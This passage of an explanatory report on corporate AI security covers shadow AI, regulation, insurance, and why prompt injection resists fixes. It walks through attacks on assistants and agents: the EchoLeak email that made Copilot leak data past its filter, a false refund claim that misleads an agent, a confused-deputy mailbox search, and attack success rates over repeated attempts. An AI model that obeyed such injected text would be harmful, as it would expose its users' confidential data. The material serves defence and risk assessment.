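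The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because SANS argues against banning all AI, while the agencies want limits on agents. An employee can open a chatbot on a personal phone even if the company forbids it. Connecting an agent to the payroll system is harder because the agent needs an account or key, which the company can refuse to issue. But an employee who already has payroll access could build an agent that inherits it, so the refusal works only if the company also restricts who can build such agents.

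In SANS's own guidelines, Abugharbia and colleagues advise keeping information away from a model if the model must never disclose it, which is a narrower kind of refusal. That advice is close to what the agencies recommend, and it would make little sense if every control were easy to bypass.

It is plausible that delaying AI deployment leads employees to use AI without their employer's knowledge, but the available surveys do not test this. The finding that 71% of UK employees have used unapproved tools does not separate companies that ban AI from companies that provide an approved assistant. A useful study would measure unapproved use at the same companies before and after they introduced an approved assistant. If employees kept using their personal accounts just as often, the case against a ban would be much weaker.

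The agencies' rule about low-risk tasks is also flawed, because an agent can have dangerous access even when its task looks harmless. In their own procurement example, the attacker got in through a low-risk tool. The rule against broad access is therefore more useful.

Some firms hold projects back. Costa, who works for the IT services company HCLTech, cites evidence that security, privacy and regulation are among the main barriers to wider use of AI. Costa also describes systems that work technically but are unfit for live use because nobody can answer for what they do. This suggests that security teams have some power, but it doesn't show how many projects they stop, because the numbers in Costa's chart of projects dropping out at each stage are illustrative.

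Costa also cites a finding that most corporate generative AI connections lack single sign-on, a basic control that gives staff one managed login for company software. Yet security holds up many AI projects. One likely explanation for both is that official projects wait for approval while tools that nobody submits for review go straight into use.

A company can deploy a tool with restrictions while it reviews the tool's security. Suppose the imaginary tool could save $25,000 a month while handling only non-sensitive data. Using it that way during the six-month review, the company would forgo only the other $15,000 a month, or $90,000 in all. If the restricted version carried no breach risk, the review would pay for itself at any risk above 1.8%, so the original 2% would justify it. These figures are also invented, but they show how the agencies' limits could make a review affordable without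 a ban.

### Why the law has added little pressure

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change their use, output or performance, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Where appropriate, the defences must cover corrupted training data, inputs designed to make a model fail, and attacks on confidentiality.

The Act classes a system as high-risk because of its purpose, such as screening job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan, or because it is a safety component in certain products. An ordinary document assistant would usually fall outside the definition, even if it could read many confidential files, and so would most agents that pay invoices or sort email.

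Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it in July. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in regulated products. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

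The law also gives vendors a reason to hurry. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the duties begin, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Selling one unit in time also exempts later units of the same type and model. A vendor that launches a CV-screening tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged without meeting Article 15, but a competitor that launches in January 2028 cannot. The exemption may not last, because vendors often revise AI products. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

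The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied to employers. Since February 2025, organisations that use AI had been required to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support staff knowledge, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Older and more general laws still apply. The Omnibus leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in force, and Article 32 requires organisations to protect personal data, including data that passes through a chatbot, with security appropriate to the risk. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has made the management of banks, insurers and other financial firms responsible for technology risk, and has required the firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. A paid AI service belongs in that register,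 but an employee's free account is unlikely to appear there.

These laws set general duties and leave each firm to work out what an AI agent may access. Penalties usually come after something has gone wrong, and often don't come at all. ComplexDiscovery reports that in IBM's 2026 study, organisations paid a regulatory fine in about one in five shadow AI incidents. A department deciding whether to wait six months for a review could reasonably expect to avoid a fine if it went ahead without waiting.

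The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 15. NIST's AI risk framework is voluntary. Lee describes the government's AI Action Plan as a call for faster adoption across government and critical infrastructure, alongside new requirements on matters such as vendor transparency. Lee's table of AI rules makes American law look stricter than it is. It includes an executive order on safe AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. It also lists a California bill on advanced models as enacted in September 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill that month.

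Some American firms do have binding duties under sector rules. The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule requires mortgage brokers and other financial firms outside banking to give each authorised user access only to the customer information they need. A broker that lets an AI assistant show every customer's file to every employee would have trouble meeting that requirement.

### What insurers ask and what they exclude

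Insurance can reduce a company's losses from deploying AI before securing it. DSIT found that 47% of UK businesses had some form of insurance against cyber risks. If an insurer would pay $4 million of the hypothetical $5 million loss, the company would bear only $1 million, and the review would be worth its cost only if the risk of that loss were above 24%. An insurer can correct this by charging more when a customer's AI is poorly secured, or by refusing cover.

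British insurers already use their prices to encourage ordinary security measures. Some organisations told DSIT that they needed Cyber Essentials to get affordable cover. Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for basic controls in five areas, including firewalls and user access, but none of the areas is specific to AI. The share of large businesses holding it rose from 21% to 35% in a year, although client demands probably contributed too.

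Insurers have also begun to ask about AI. An underwriter in Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* now asks customers which models they use, how they decided to use them and how they check that the results are accurate. These are sensible questions for an insurer worried about bad advice, but they don't cover what the AI can access, so a company could answer them all well and still have an agent that can open all of the company's files.

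Other insurers are excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that one of them removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that this exclusion is optional and applies to general liability policies. Companies usually claim for a data breach under a separate cyber policy, which the exclusion does not change.

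Cyber policies may still cover some AI losses, including privacy claims and business interruption, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Adversa AI, a security company, reports that most cyber insurers are confirming cover for AI-driven attacks. That should help a company whose staff fall for a convincing fake email, but it is unclear whether the policy would pay if an attacker tricked the company's own AI agent. Axa XL offers an addition to its cyber policies that covers the poisoning of training data, but it is for businesses that develop their own generative models and would do little for a company that only buys an assistant.

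The insurer Berkley wrote the exclusion most likely to worry a board. Adversa AI reports that the exclusion applies to any actual or alleged use of AI, and that Berkley filed it for policies that protect directors and professionals against claims. A director who could lose personal protection has a much stronger reason to ask about an AI project than one who only reads about the risk.

It is unclear how many customers will face such terms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Carrier Management (2026) that insurers were still weighing their options, but she expected them to adopt AI exclusions quickly in most types of policy. The law firm Fenwick compares the change to how insurers earlier came to handle cyber risk.

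An insurance exclusion makes the company bear its own AI losses, which should make a review more attractive. But it applies equally to companies that restrict their agents and those that do not. Insurers could reward that work directly by charging lower premiums to companies that can prove they restrict access, as some British insurers already do with Cyber Essentials.

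## Why do ordinary security tools fail to enforce rules on AI systems?

A company that wants to prove it restricts its AI will probably start with the security tools it already owns. A login system controls which accounts may open which files, a scanner checks outgoing messages for confidential data, and analysts watch the logs. These tools suit conventional software, which does much the same job every day and doesn't follow instructions in the documents it processes. They are less suited to language models, because one sentence in an email may change what a model does.

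### Instructions and data in one stream

Databases once had a similar weakness, and developers found a fix. Suppose a web shop looks up customers by inserting the name a visitor types into a command written in SQL, the language of most databases. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead, the database may run it as part of the command. This attack, called SQL injection, is nearly 30 years old and can expose a whole database, according to David C.

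Parameterised queries fix this. The shop's software sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the name separately. The database interprets the command before filling in the blank, so it treats whatever goes there as a name, even if it looks like SQL. This works without anyone having to recognise the attack, and repeated attempts are no more likely to succeed.

A language model has no such blank. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents into one sequence. The model predicts each new token from that whole sequence. A developer can put markers around a document and tell the model to treat everything between them only as data, but the markers and that instruction are also tokens in the sequence. Training may have made the model likely to respect them, but nothing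 forces it to. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful but says they "do not create a hard security boundary".

David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that process instructions and untrusted text in one shared representation with no enforced separation. Part of the argument is that training covers a finite number of examples, but the same command can be worded in infinitely many ways, so good behaviour in training cannot guarantee that the model will resist a new wording. The proof does not establish how often attacks succeed, so it would hold even for a model that failed once in a million attempts.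 It also does not rule out perfect prevention in a different kind of model, with separate channels for instructions and data.

Even separate channels for instructions and data would not protect every decision. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as settling disputes between buyers and sellers. In one case, the user tells the agent to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence falsely gives the authorised total as $1,074.99. The false statement contains no command, so a system that perfectly separated instructions from data would correctly label it as data, and the agent could still believe it and overpay. A database would store the same statement, but it doesn't decide refunds by reading what it stores.

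### A system prompt is a request

Many developers write rules such as "never reveal salaries" or "do not use the payment tool" into the system prompt. The model receives the rule as text in the same sequence as a message meant to override it, so whether the rule holds depends on how the model responds to both. The rule can look enforced because the model usually follows it.

In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) measured how often models follow such rules. All three work for HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems. They gave 32 model configurations a rule in the system prompt, followed by a user request that conflicted with it. The models followed the rule 84.6% of the time on average, and the best, GPT 5.4, did so 98.3% of the time. The models obeyed a ban on one tool 89.5% of the time, but a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. An administrator can enforce a ban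 on all tools completely, whatever the model, by disconnecting them.

Adding a prompt instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% on a matched set of scenarios. A stricter version that dictated the exact wording of the refusal scored 85.0%, but its scoring counted refusals in other words as failures, so the lower score doesn't prove that models broke the rule more often.

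Models did worse when the conflicting instruction arrived through a tool, for instance in an email or a web page. On average they resisted it 69.6% of the time, although Claude Opus 4.6 resisted it in every scenario. VentureBeat reports that an attack on the same model failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model operated software through a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Newer models resist better, but a company can't use a score from one setting to predict how often its own assistant will fail.

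Abugharbia and colleagues therefore regard system prompts as "tactical mitigation only" and advise putting access controls outside the model. A system prompt is still worth writing, since most users are not trying to get around it, but it shouldn't be the only thing that keeps an employee from reading the salary list.

### Access checks built for people

Suppose a company gives all its staff an email assistant that uses one account that can read every mailbox. A sales representative asks the assistant what the finance director has written about redundancies.

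The chat program checks the representative's login, which is valid, and passes the question to the model. The model issues a tool call to search the finance director's mailbox. The mail server receives the request from the assistant's account, confirms that the account has permission to read every mailbox, and returns the messages. The assistant summarises them for the representative.

The chat program verified that the representative may use the assistant, and the mail server verified that the assistant may read the mailbox, but nothing checked whether the representative may read the mailbox. The assistant has become a confused deputy, even though the login system and the mail server both worked correctly.

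The mail server's log records that the assistant opened the finance director's mailbox at 10:14. The entry looks like hundreds of others, because the assistant also opens that mailbox whenever the director asks for something. The name of the representative who made the request may be in the chat program's log, but an investigator would need a reason to look and would then have to match the two logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that legitimate-looking logs like these delay detection.

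An outsider without a login could exploit the same gap by sending the representative an email with a hidden instruction. When the representative asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant reads the instruction and may search the director's mailbox. If it does, it is acting for the outsider, who has no account at the company and therefore no permissions for the mail server to check.

A partial fix is to run the assistant with its user's rights, as Microsoft 365 Copilot does. The mail server would then refuse the representative's request. But if the outsider's email reached the finance director, the hidden instruction would run with the director's rights. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* points out that the user never sees such an attack.

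Inherited rights are also broader than most tasks need. Companies can tolerate this in employees partly because employees open only a small share of the files available to them and would be suspicious of an email telling them to collect the rest. An agent can open all the files quickly and may obey the email. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Developers can fix a conventional program that attackers have learned to trick, but they can only make a language model less likely to be tricked and limit the damage when it is.

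Narrower rights are hard to define in advance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares agents with phone apps. A phone app generally has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent receives each task in everyday language and may discover parts of the task in documents along the way. The administrator who creates its account has to guess what access it will need, and granting too much draws fewer complaints than granting too little.

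Checking permissions only at start-up also lets an attacker misuse an agent's access later. In another hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker takes over a scheduling component in a company's customer support agent. The agent still relies on the permission decision stored at start-up, so the attacker can use the agent to change customer accounts. The attacker then reaches the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

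Checking once is less risky with employees, who usually log out at the end of the day, than with an agent, which may run for weeks and read new text at every step. Checking each request would have helped that company only if the check tested the right thing. If the mail server rechecked the email assistant's account before every search, the account would pass every time.

Keys that never change make these faults worse. A company that copies one key into five agents can't tell from the key which of them acted, and a thief who finds it in one agent gets the access that all five have. Replacing the key means updating all five at the same time, which gives busy teams a reason to put it off.

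Few companies know enough about their agents to find such problems. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026) reports that only 21% of executives had a complete view of what their agents could access, which tools they used or what data they touched. The figure comes from a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, which promotes a security framework for agents. Omar Khawaja, a security executive at the data company Databricks, says existing controls are designed to protect things that stay the same, whereas AI components change constantly.

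### Filters that look for fixed patterns

Data-loss prevention software scans outgoing text, commonly for fixed patterns such as a 16-digit card number, the word "confidential" or a passage copied from a known file. This works when people copy and paste.

Language models rarely copy their source text word for word. Asked to summarise a secret takeover plan, a document assistant might write that the firm expects to own its largest rival by March. That sentence reveals the secret but contains no card number, label or passage from the file for a security tool to match. This can happen without an attacker. If an employee asks for the summary in Portuguese for a colleague in Lisbon, the result may not share a single phrase with the original.

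Models can also convert text into other formats. Abugharbia and colleagues warn that models often handle encoded text without explicit instructions, and that encoded or compressed prompts and answers may get past security measures. They add that developers often tailor a model's own safeguards to its main training language, so those safeguards may be weaker in other languages. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend data-loss controls tuned to the behaviour of AI agents, but do not explain how to tune them.

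A company could replace the pattern scanner with a second language model that classifies messages by meaning. That model would catch many paraphrases and translations, but it would make mistakes, and an attacker could write text designed to mislead it too.

### Why an error rate is not a boundary

If a filter stops 95% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, of getting through at least once. A correctly written parameterised query stops every SQL injection attempt, so repeated attempts don't improve the attacker's chances.

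Attempts are independent if one failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. Real attempts are seldom fully independent. If the filter always gives the same answer to the same text, an attacker who sends one message 50 times still has only a 5% chance of getting it through.

Differences between targets also lower the result. If half the companies using the filter are set up so that each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and the other half cannot be breached this way, the average chance on a first attempt is still 5%. After 50 attempts, the average chance of at least one success is about 50%, because repeated attempts never succeed against the second group.

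The last column of this table shows a real case. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often "very strong" attacks beat that model in a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm. Gray Swan tested a model rather than a filter, but the same arithmetic applies to any defence with an error rate.

| Attempts | Independent, 5% each | Half of targets at 10%, half at 0% | Claude Opus 4.5, measured |
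|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 33.6% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | no figure |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 63% |

Assuming that attempts are independent gives a fairly accurate estimate for ten attempts but greatly overestimates the attacker's chance of success over 100, probably because some attacks or targets in the benchmark were much harder than others. Even so, a defence that fails 63% of the time against a persistent attacker can't be the only protection for a payroll system.

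An attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed more often than a calculation that treats attempts as independent would suggest. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated a defence that marked untrusted text and used a language model to detect attacks. About 7% of single attempts got through, but an attacker who adapted over up to 25 attempts always succeeded, compared with about 82% of the time if the attempts were independent. The simulation assumes that defences weaken as the attacker keeps trying. Results for the larger of the two real models tested contradicted that assumption, so the 100% success rate is a worst case rather than a forecast.

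Error rates also vary by kind of attack, so a single figure can't show how well a defence works against each. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, attacks on the agent's objective succeeded 2.4% of the time against one defence that detects and removes suspicious text, but false claims about the current state of affairs, such as the invented refund total, succeeded 12.1% of the time. A vendor who tests a filter only against obvious commands will report a lower error rate than its customers will see.

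Lower error rates do slow attackers down. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a success rate of 0.2% for one attempt against Claude Opus 5 and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The second figure would be 3.0% if the attempts were independent. Assuming independence, an attacker with a 5% chance per attempt needs 14 attempts for an even chance of success, while one with a 0.2% chance needs about 350.

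David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and suggests that defenders log failed tool calls so that they can respond early. This works less well if the attacker can practise elsewhere, because the target company would not see those failures. Abugharbia and colleagues warn that someone with a copy of the model, or of a similar public one, can experiment on it until they find an attack that works.

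### The faults that ordinary tools do catch

Many AI breaches don't require cleverly worded input. In IBM's 2026 study, the causes of AI incidents often included vulnerable applications, badly configured cloud services and compromised APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Incident rates were similar for open-source AI and AI from outside vendors, which suggests that the choice of model mattered less than the systems around it. IBM's summary doesn't give the share of incidents from each cause, so it can't show how many ordinary security tools would have prevented.

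Those tools can find faults of this kind. A network scan can reveal an interface that answers without a login, and a configuration checker can flag a storage folder that is open to the internet. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to manage AI security within their existing security programmes because AI systems run on the same computers and networks as everything else. An administrator can also use ordinary account permissions to limit the email assistant to one team's mailboxes, and the mail server will block access to the rest whatever the model requests.

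Such limits have to cover every route. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a coding agent that needed a person's approval to run many commands that could send data out, but not to run one that looked harmless. An attack could use that command to leak secret keys.

IBM's list of causes may also undercount prompt injection, which is harder for an investigator to recognise than an open storage folder. An injected agent leaves a record of a trusted account doing things it had permission to do. SC Media argues, however, that the best-known examples are still research demonstrations and that no widely understood, company-wide disaster has yet occurred. The injections that companies in IBM's study did identify cost an average of $5.89 million.

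A company with limited time would do well to look first for open interfaces and excessive permissions. It already has the tools to find them, and a successful prompt injection can't use permissions that the company has removed from the agent.

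## What happens to organisations whose AI systems are unmanaged?

Unmanaged AI systems can cause harm even without an attacker. An employee can expose customer records by pasting them into the wrong chatbot, and an AI company can leave its users' chats open to anyone who finds the address. Attackers can get in through a stolen token, an email with hidden instructions or a plug-in that copies everything it handles. Each of these has happened, although in some cases only researchers are known to have got in.

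### A bank and an unapproved tool

On 5 May 2026, Community Bank in Pennsylvania learned that confidential customer information had gone into an unauthorised AI application. Its parent company, CB Financial Services, told investors six days later in a *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice that American companies must file after important events. The information included names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers, which are often enough for a thief to apply for credit in someone else's name.

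The company has not said which application was used, who used it or how many customers were affected. The law firm WSGR presumes that an employee wanted to save time. The filing confirms that the data was disclosed but contains no evidence that anyone later misused it. Payments, customer accounts and the bank's core systems kept working.

The filing does not identify the missing control either. The bank had not authorised the application, yet nothing stopped the records from reaching it. A gateway that blocks unapproved chatbots might have prevented this, if the person was using one of the bank's devices. CB Financial Services promised to strengthen its existing controls, add new ones and improve its monitoring, but did not describe these changes.

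The company judged the incident material, meaning important enough that investors should know about it, because of the volume and sensitivity of the data, even though it expected no material effect on its finances. According to WSGR, this was the first such filing to result from unauthorised use of an AI tool. The filing gives other listed companies a precedent for treating a careless upload as seriously as a break-in.

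Much of the cost of a data exposure comes later. Most American states give a company between 30 and 90 days to notify the people whose data it exposed. Several law firms had announced investigations on behalf of customers by the end of May. WSGR expects new legal arguments about whether a company enforced its AI policy, and whether a lack of technical controls was itself a failure to take reasonable security measures. If courts accept those arguments, an unenforced policy could count against a company by showing that its managers knew about the risk.

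In IBM's 2026 study of breached organisations, breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, 8% more than the average for all breaches. ComplexDiscovery reports that 49% of shadow AI incidents led to data loss or compromise, 42% disrupted operations and 35% damaged the organisation's reputation. The 49% figure depends on what respondents counted as a loss. Some would include any customer list that an employee pasted into a chatbot, while others would include only a list that a criminal later obtained.

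### A database with no login

Text that employees paste into an outside chatbot is only as safe as the provider's storage. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to the internet without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys.

The missing control was a login on the database, which DeepSeek quickly closed after Wiz reported the fault. Wiz had shown that an outsider could read the data, but it is unclear whether anyone else had already done so. An employer whose staff used DeepSeek through personal accounts would have had no practical way to find out whether its documents were in those logs.

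Attackers can also cost a company money without touching its data. Businesses that build on a commercial AI model usually pay for each request, and the provider uses a secret key to identify which customer to bill. In 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled several cases in which attackers broke into companies' cloud accounts and used their AI services at the victims' expense. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day, and that the worst cases reached $1 million before the abuse stopped. In one case, a network of hijacked computers used leaked credentials to send millions of requests in about 24 hours.

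At $100,000 a day, a company that checks its cloud bill monthly could lose $3 million before anyone noticed. Mandiant's cases involved break-ins and leaked credentials, but a server that passes requests to a paid model and requires no login would let strangers run up the same bill without breaking in.

### One employee who clicked "Allow All"

The best documented case of 2026 began with an AI product that the victim had never bought. In June 2025, Context AI launched a consumer office suite with agents that could build presentations and spreadsheets and act in a user's other applications. The agents accessed those applications with OAuth tokens. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account elsewhere without sharing the password. The program receives a token and presents it with each request.

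Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, was not a Context AI customer, but at least one of its employees signed up for Context AI's product with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), the company detected an intruder in its cloud servers in March 2026, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate, informed one customer and shut the servers down. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken some consumer users' tokens.

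According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the attacker used this access to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and through it reached the employee's Vercel account and then Vercel's internal systems. There the attacker decrypted environment variables that were not marked as sensitive. Environment variables are settings that an application loads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and keys. Customers can mark a variable as sensitive to stop anyone from reading it back.

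The attacker therefore obtained customers' data, unlike in a research demonstration. Vercel says the incident affected a limited subset of customers, plus a small number it found later, but gives no total. The Hacker News (2026) reported that someone using the name ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and offered the stolen data for $2 million. The offer is not evidence that anyone paid or that the seller carried out the attack.

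A stolen database password works until somebody changes it. Vercel therefore warned customers that deleting their projects or accounts would not make them safe, and told them to replace the exposed secrets first. It also checked with GitHub, Microsoft and others that nobody had tampered with the software packages it publishes. Many other companies build their websites with those packages, so a malicious change could have spread the attack much further.

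Vercel traces the incident to Context AI, while Context AI points out that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access. The two accounts are compatible, though each company has an interest in stressing the other's part. Context AI could have stopped the attack by protecting the tokens better, and Vercel could have stopped it by blocking any application that its administrators had not approved from connecting to its Google Workspace. Even after the attacker got in, customers would have lost less if Vercel had made every variable unreadable by default.

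Of these measures, the restriction on outside applications is the one most companies could copy. It would have worked even if nobody at Vercel had heard of Context AI and the employee had not read the permissions screen carefully.

Context AI has since closed its consumer product and strengthened the security of its remaining cloud systems. Vercel introduced stronger default settings for variables and an activity log that is easier to search. It declared the incident closed on 16 October, almost six months after its first public notice.

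Multifactor authentication would not have stopped this attack. Yagub Rahimov, chief executive of the software vendor Polygraf AI, explains in SecurityBrief UK that the attacker "simply used a valid token exactly as it was permitted to be used". Rahimov compares the attack to the 2025 thefts from Salesloft, whose Drift product is an AI chatbot for sales teams. Attackers stole tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software and used them to get into hundreds of companies' systems. A supplier that holds tokens for many customers is a more valuable target than any one customer, and customers may not know how well the supplier protects those tokens.

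### An email that gives orders

An attacker who can get a message to an AI assistant may not need a token. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email along with internal material, follow the instructions and produce an answer that sent confidential data to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything.

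Because Copilot runs with its user's rights, the outsider could have reached any email, file or chat that Copilot could retrieve for that employee. Microsoft had a filter to detect hidden instructions, but the researchers got past it by wording the email as if it were meant for a human reader.

The last control to fail was Microsoft's limit on where an answer could send data. The researchers found a way out through services that Microsoft trusted. Without that exception, the limit would have kept the data inside even after Copilot had obeyed the email.

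Aim Security showed that the theft was possible, and Microsoft said no customers had been affected. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. Customers had nothing to install and could not have fixed it themselves, but attackers could have stolen less from a company that had already removed employees' access to old files. EchoLeak is good evidence that indirect prompt injection can work against a widely used office product with several defences in place, but it does not show how often criminals try it.

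### A plug-in that changed after installation

Agents often connect to other services through small add-on programs that anyone can publish. Many of these programs use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In September 2025, Koi Security reported that a package called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the Postmark delivery service, had been secretly copying those emails to its developer. Postmark had no connection with the package.

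The first 15 versions of the package did only what users expected. The next version contained one new line of code that added a hidden recipient to every message. A company that had inspected an earlier version before installing it would have found nothing wrong, but could then have received the malicious version through a routine update. Such a company lacked a rule against running a new version until somebody had checked it.

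This package was in real use, but nobody has established how many messages it copied. Koi Security estimated from downloads that about 300 organisations were affected. The developer removed the package from the public library where users had found it, which stopped new installations but left existing copies running. Postmark advised users to delete the package and change any passwords they had sent by email.

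The agent in this case made no mistake. It wrote the right message to the right person, and its own record of the task would have looked normal. Only a check on the outgoing mail would have revealed the extra recipient.

### Common incidents and expensive ones

IBM's 2026 study gives a rough idea of how often different AI incidents happen and what they cost. ComplexDiscovery lists the average costs of six incident types and the shares of the two that organisations reported most.

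| Type of AI incident | Average cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | $6.07 million | below 27% |
| Prompt injection | $5.89 million | below 27% |
| Badly configured cloud services | $5.25 million | 27% |
| Malicious models | $4.94 million | below 27% |
| Model evasion (inputs designed to make a model fail) | $4.72 million | below 27% |
| Compromised connected applications, interfaces or plug-ins | $4.37 million | 27% |

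In a model inversion attack, someone studies a model's answers to work out the confidential data it was trained on. IBM notes that the attacker does not need access to the original data. If a hospital trained a model on patients' records, for instance, an outsider who could query the model might reconstruct some of those records.

A security team that prioritised by cost per incident would start with the data used to train its models and the documents its assistants can read, while one that prioritised by frequency would start with its cloud settings and connected applications. The total loss from each type of incident depends on both cost and frequency. If the 27% shares apply to incidents, then of every 100 AI incidents, 27 would involve badly configured cloud services and cost about $142 million in total, and another 27 would involve connected applications and cost about $118 million.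 Prompt injection would have to account for 20 of the 100 to cost as much as connected applications, and 24 to cost as much as cloud services.

Frequency affects this result more than cost does. The most expensive type of fault costs only 39% more than the cheapest, while one type can easily be several times as common as another. Configuration faults are also easier to find and fix than prompt injection. A typical company should therefore address the common faults first.

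That order can reverse depending on which AI systems a company runs. Model inversion poses little risk to a business that buys an assistant and has never trained a model on its own records, whatever the average cost. But if a business has an agent that reads email from strangers and can approve payments, it should worry about prompt injection before it has finished checking every cloud setting, because an average across hundreds of firms is a poor guide to the risk from such an agent.

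The cost ranking is also fragile. If the 27% is a share of the roughly 126 firms with an AI incident, the two most common types each affected about 34 firms, and the rest affected fewer. If, for example, 15 firms reported model inversion and 14 of them lost $5 million each, a $21 million loss at the last firm would produce the $6.07 million average.

Even the frequencies are uncertain. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) reports that at about one in five affected companies, attackers got in through a compromised interface, a connected application or a badly configured cloud service. This figure is hard to reconcile with two separate shares of 27%.

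Joos also reports that incidents involving AI cost an average of $5.33 million, and the others $4.70 million. If every breach belongs to one group or the other, IBM's overall average of $4.99 million implies that about 46% of breaches involved AI. That is more than twice the 21% of firms that reported an incident involving an AI model or application, so the $5.33 million probably covers shadow AI as well. The $630,000 difference does not show that AI made those breaches more expensive, because large companies may both use more AI and have more to lose.

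### Faster attackers

A company that scans for open interfaces every 90 days will leave a new one exposed for 45 days on average, and attackers now need far less time than that to find it. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents.

Some attackers use software that security professionals built for simulated attacks on their clients. The software's agents search all of a target's internet-connected systems for weaknesses and try to exploit them in quick succession. The consequences have ranged from outages to attackers gaining control of systems, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

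An attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina shows how little skill attackers can need when they use AI. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, told a conference that the attacker chose the target and asked the model for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a SQL injection flaw.

The NCSC found familiar weaknesses, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists as faulty interfaces, default or leaked credentials and configuration mistakes. The tools give attackers speed and persistence at a low price. They do not give a typical attacker any new capability, as the agency emphasised in a passage quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

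These weaknesses closely match the most common AI incidents in IBM's study. An agent that tries every address a company has will also find a model server with no login, although the NCSC did not report that attackers were looking for AI systems in particular.

NCSC officials wrote that good security practice, modern methods such as checking every access request, and careful use of technical controls could prevent "nearly everything" the agency had seen. This is the judgement of people who handle incidents, not a test result, and it can cover only the attacks they knew about. It is consistent with the agency's annual report for the year to August 2026. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, that report found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing,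 misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote services.

Basic security controls can prevent some of the harm from a company's own AI, but not all of it. A password would have protected DeepSeek's database, and restricting outside applications would probably have protected Vercel. But Copilot's customers could not have removed the EchoLeak flaw by following good practice, and Community Bank's filing does not mention an attacker.

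Current attacks are fairly easy to notice because agents that try everything leave many traces. Google's analysts, quoted by Help Net Security, expect the attacks to become stealthier as the tools and models improve. Companies that rely on detecting these traces may have limited time to fix the weaknesses being exploited.

Weak AI security at one company can also help criminals attack others, and a company that fails to protect its AI keys may end up paying for such an attack. The NCSC lists illegal resellers of AI access among attackers' suppliers, and Help Net Security reports that thieves use underground shops to sell access stolen from victims' cloud accounts.

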